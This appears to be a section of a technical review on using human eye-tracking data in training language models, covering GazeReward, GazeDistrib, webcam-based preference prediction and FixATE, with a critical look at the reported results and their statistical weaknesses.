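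## Gaze in the training of language models

Some researchers use gaze to train language models. Here the environment is a text, the state is the prompt plus the words written so far, each action adds a word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), and the policy is the language model itself. The gaze map becomes a list of reading times, one for each word. Suppose the operator asks a language model how to fetch the left cup safely. One answer starts with the cup and another with the bottle, and she prefers the second. We can't tell from her choice which words decided it, but an eye tracker could record which ones she looked at longest.

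A reward model scores each response, and training pushes the score of the response a person preferred above the score of the one she rejected. The loss is the same as in T-REX, with two responses in place of two demonstrations. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### GazeReward

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, add reading times to the reward model's input. Their method, GazeReward, has three steps:

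1. A small gaze network estimates how long a reader would spend on each token of the prompt and response. One version predicts only the total reading time, including rereading. Another also predicts the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations, the share of readers who look at the word at all, and the time before they move past it.
2. A second small network turns these values into an embedding, a list of numbers in the format that the reward model uses for words.
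3. The software either puts the gaze embeddings in front of the text, between two special markers, or adds each one to the embedding of its own token.

The reward model then scores the response as usual. The gaze network stays fixed throughout.

The researchers trained reward models on two English preference datasets. OASST1, in which volunteers ranked responses, provided 6,567 training pairs and 416 test pairs. HelpSteer2 provided 5,938 training pairs and 364 test pairs, and the response rated more helpful counted as the preferred one. The baseline was the same model trained on the same pairs without gaze. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, with a range across the versions of GazeReward. The researchers also ran a separate test, RewardBench, on the models trained on OASST1.

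| Test | Model | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 68.3–71.5 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 68.9–70.2 |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 67.6–71.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 57.9–62.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7 | 58.5–62.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 56.0–58.7 |
| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 52.5–58.5 |
| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9 | 54.9–58.4 |
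| RewardBench | Mistral 7B | 41.2 | 59.9–60.5 |

Every version with gaze beat its baseline, but the gains of "over 10%" that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report are relative. The largest gain on HelpSteer2, from 53.3% to 62.4%, is 9.1 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. The gain of more than 40% for Mistral on RewardBench looks impressive mainly because the baseline scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

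#### Whose gaze it is

No one who gave these preferences wore an eye tracker. Each gaze network was trained on data from fewer than 120 people reading other texts. The predicted reading times depend only on the words, so they are the same for two volunteers who prefer different responses and can't reflect either volunteer's priorities.

As with AGIL's predicted gaze, the reward model could in principle infer the reading times from its ordinary input, though they may help when it has only about 6,000 training examples. But the gain could also come from the extra parameters or the longer input. A good check would be to give the reward model reading times from a different response. *Seeing Eye to AI* doesn't include this check, but *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) reports a similar control for a model that answers questions about images. Shuffling the gaze recordings between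 examples reduced the model's match with human gaze from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, but its accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 55.9% with the correct recordings.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, give another reason for caution. They trained one version of GazeReward six times on OASST1 and got an average of 69.2%, almost the same as the original 69.3%. But the standard deviation between runs was 4.9 points, while the original paper reported a spread of 0.6 over three runs. If a single run can easily be off by 5 points, a 4-point difference from the baseline is not very convincing.

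Lee and colleagues then spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, since readers take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at. A token k places away gets a weight proportional to exp(−k² / 2σ²), and the model learns separate values of σ for the left and right in training. Accuracy rose to 74.8%. The learned spread was wider on the right (3.47 tokens, against 0.80 on the left), and people reading English also take in more text on the right. That resemblance may not matter much, because a spread with the same width on both sides reached 74.2%, and on HelpSteer2 the learned spread was wider on the left.

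With the equal spread, σ was 3.28, so a token in the middle of a text keeps about 1 / (3.28 × √(2π)) = 12% of its own reading time. If the benefit came from knowing exactly which words readers look at longest, this much blurring should have reduced it. The blurred values may help mostly because they are smoother and easier to learn from. Lee and colleagues didn't train a reward model without gaze, so their results don't show how much of the 74.8% depends on gaze.

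### Spreading one reward over the words

A reward model normally gives one score to a whole response, which leaves the language model to work out which words earned it. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tried two remedies. The first, GazeRM, simply uses a GazeReward model to provide the score. The second, GazeDistrib, keeps an ordinary reward model and divides its score R among the tokens according to their predicted reading times t:

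rᵢ = R · exp(tᵢ) / Σ exp(tⱼ).

Suppose the response is "Move the bottle first", each word is one token, and the reward is 8.

| Word | Predicted reading time | Reward in simple proportion | Reward with GazeDistrib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 2 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| the | 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| bottle | 3 | 3.00 | 4.28 |
| first | 2 | 2.00 | 1.57 |

Galliamov and colleagues describe the shares as proportional to attention, but the exponential gives the longest look much more than a proportional share. The shares also depend on the unit of time. If every reading time were doubled, "bottle" would get 78% of the reward instead of 53%, and with times in milliseconds it would get practically all the reward.

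Gaze determines only the size of each word's share, which takes its sign from R. If the reader disliked the answer and R were −8, "bottle" would get −4.28, even if "first" was the word that annoyed her.

#### Speed and final quality

The researchers trained a LLaMA model on prompts from one preference dataset and a Mistral model on prompts from another, with three runs per method. To compare the results fairly, they scored the trained models with a separate reward model that played no part in training. The final score is each model's improvement over its score before this training.

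| Method | Steps to converge, LLaMA | Steps to converge, Mistral | Final score, LLaMA | Final score, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 41.4 | 53.4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| GazeRM | 28.3 | 29.2 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| GazeDistrib | 22.3 | 30.6 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

Training converged 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast with gaze as without it, and about 1.3 times as fast when another training algorithm, GRPO, was used. The gaze networks are tiny compared with the language models, so they add little computation to each step.

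Gaze hardly changed final quality. Scores with gaze were slightly higher for LLaMA and slightly lower for Mistral, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This is expected for GazeDistrib because the shares always add up to R, so every complete response receives the same total reward as it would without gaze, as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Like reward shaping, GazeDistrib can speed up learning without changing which responses are best.

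It is less clear that gaze caused the speed-up. In earlier work cited by Galliamov and colleagues, Chan and colleagues divided the reward according to the reward model's own attention and also found faster training. A comparison with that method, or with equal shares for every word, would show whether it matters which words get the reward. GazeRM still gives a single score per response, so its faster training needs a different explanation, perhaps a more accurate reward model.

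A network trained on other readers again predicts the gaze. GazeDistrib's score reflects people's preferences, but the method divides it according to how an average reader would read the sentence. If one person liked "Move the bottle first" because it mentioned the bottle and another liked it because it was short, the shares would be the same for both.

### Gaze from the person who chose

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded gaze from the people who gave the preferences. Their dataset comes from 59 people recruited online, who asked language models about topics they had heard of but did not know well. In 695 of the tasks, two responses appeared side by side and the person said which was better. A webcam estimated where they were looking about ten times a second, and the website recorded the mouse's position.

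The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict each preference from features such as how long the person spent on each response and how far they read. They used these predictions to train eight small language models. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Information used | Correct predictions | Improvement in score after training |
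|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Recorded gaze therefore contains some information about the person's preference that the text does not. But adding gaze to mouse data raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the language models improved less with both kinds of data than with mouse data alone. Chang and colleagues suspect that their model fitted noise in the webcam data. Mouse data worked so well partly because people had to scroll through long responses, so the mouse's position showed how far they had read. Gaze was more useful for short responses.

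The 64.2% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features from all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every feature, accuracy was 60.7%. This kind of reward model also can't score a response until someone has read it, so each new round of training needs new readers.

Two related studies recorded people's gaze as they judged responses or images. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people and found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected responses. Reading times also correlated more strongly with language models' attention for preferred responses. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* found that gaze predicted both which of two images people chose and how confident they were. In *Improving Vision-LLMs with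 Human Cognitive Signals*, Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis propose to record gaze during preference annotation and compare it with predicted gaze in training. This would be the most useful next experiment, but so far it is only a plan.

### Difficult words and valued words

People may look at a word for a long time because it is hard to read, not because they value it. Galliamov and colleagues treat reading time as a sign of both processing load and importance. In their predictions, verbs scored 0.27 on average, nouns 0.23, and words such as "the" 0.04. These differences would appear equally in right and wrong answers.

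Difficult text is less of a problem for GazeReward, because the reward model learns from people's choices how to interpret long reading times. If readers tend to reject responses full of obscure words, the model can learn to lower the score when readers spend a long time on such words. The reading times would then improve its predictions even though they wouldn't show what the reader valued.

GazeDistrib has no such safeguard. Suppose the response were "Move the decanter first", and the less common word had a predicted reading time of 4 instead of 3. Because it is harder to read, "decanter" would get 6.06 of the 8 points, compared with 4.28 for "bottle", even if the reader liked both versions equally. It would also get more of the blame in a response she disliked, so the effect might largely cancel out over many responses. This could be one reason that final quality did not suffer.

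The recordings by Chang and colleagues provide a partial test. People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read more of it, so reading time didn't depend only on difficulty. But this result is about whole responses, and someone may read an answer to the end because she likes it and still pause longest at a word she doesn't know.

To settle the question for single words, researchers would have to ask readers which passages influenced them and compare those with equally difficult passages that did not. Chang and colleagues have some of these data. After each conversation, they asked people to copy out a sentence, to check whether people look at the sentences they consider significant, but they have not yet analysed the answers.

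### FixATE

Voila-A, described earlier, uses a person's current gaze to work out what she is asking about. FixATE, introduced in *Through Their Eyes* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), instead learns how each person usually looks at a screen and uses this to predict what she will click. Its purpose is to simulate users of a film recommendation page, so that companies can test such pages without recruiting people.

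The data come from 83 people who browsed pages of 15 film posters while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, so each person's clicks are paired with their own gaze. In more than 90% of 575 sessions, people clicked one of the two posters they had looked at longest. They probably spent some of that time just guiding the cursor to a film they had already chosen.

FixATE gives a vision-language model a picture of the page and a short profile of the user. The model itself stays fixed. The software places a soft prompt in front of its input, which is a series of learned embeddings that take the place of written words. All users share eight basic prompts, and each user has eight weights that say how to mix them. Training adjusts the prompts and weights to predict the click and to reduce

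Σ ωₙ gₙ log(gₙ / aₙ), summed over the posters n.

Here gₙ is the share of the user's looking time that went to poster n, and aₙ is the poster's share of the model's attention, as estimated by one of three methods. Without ωₙ, this would be the KL loss that GazeAct uses for robots. The factor ωₙ is roughly proportional to gₙ², so a poster with 60% of the looking time gets about nine times the weight of one with 20%.

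The researchers held out one session from each of 76 users for testing. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-VL, with the attention-estimation method that worked best for it. A random guess would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Version | Correct clicks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.5% |
| Without the gaze loss | 9.2% |
| Same mixture of prompts for every user | 9.2% |
| Without training on clicks | 13.2% |
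| Complete FixATE | 21.1% |

The gain seems to depend on personal gaze data, because training the prompts on clicks alone did not help, and neither did giving everyone the same mixture (second and third rows). A second vision-language model improved from 11.8% to between 13.2% and 19.7%, depending on how the researchers estimated attention. On pages of search results, accuracy rose from 27% to 36% for one model and from 21% to 27% for the other.

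The accuracies are based on only 76 clicks, though. An accuracy of 21.1% is 16 of those clicks, against 8 for the original model. Huang and colleagues found the gains statistically significant over five training runs, but their test does not account for the small number of clicks. They also describe the accuracies as averages over the five runs, yet every one equals a whole number of clicks out of 76, which would be unlikely for averages.

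FixATE is more likely than GazeReward to capture something about a particular person, because it learns from her own eye movements. But it learns something closer to a habit than a priority. A user's eight weights are the same on every page, and they come from about six sessions on average. They could capture that she starts at the top left or scans only the first row, but her taste in films has to come from the written profile or from whatever her past looks had in common. Tracking every customer's eyes would also be expensive, and Huang and colleagues suggest trying cursor movements as a substitute. Chang and colleagues' results with the mouse make that seem well worth testing.
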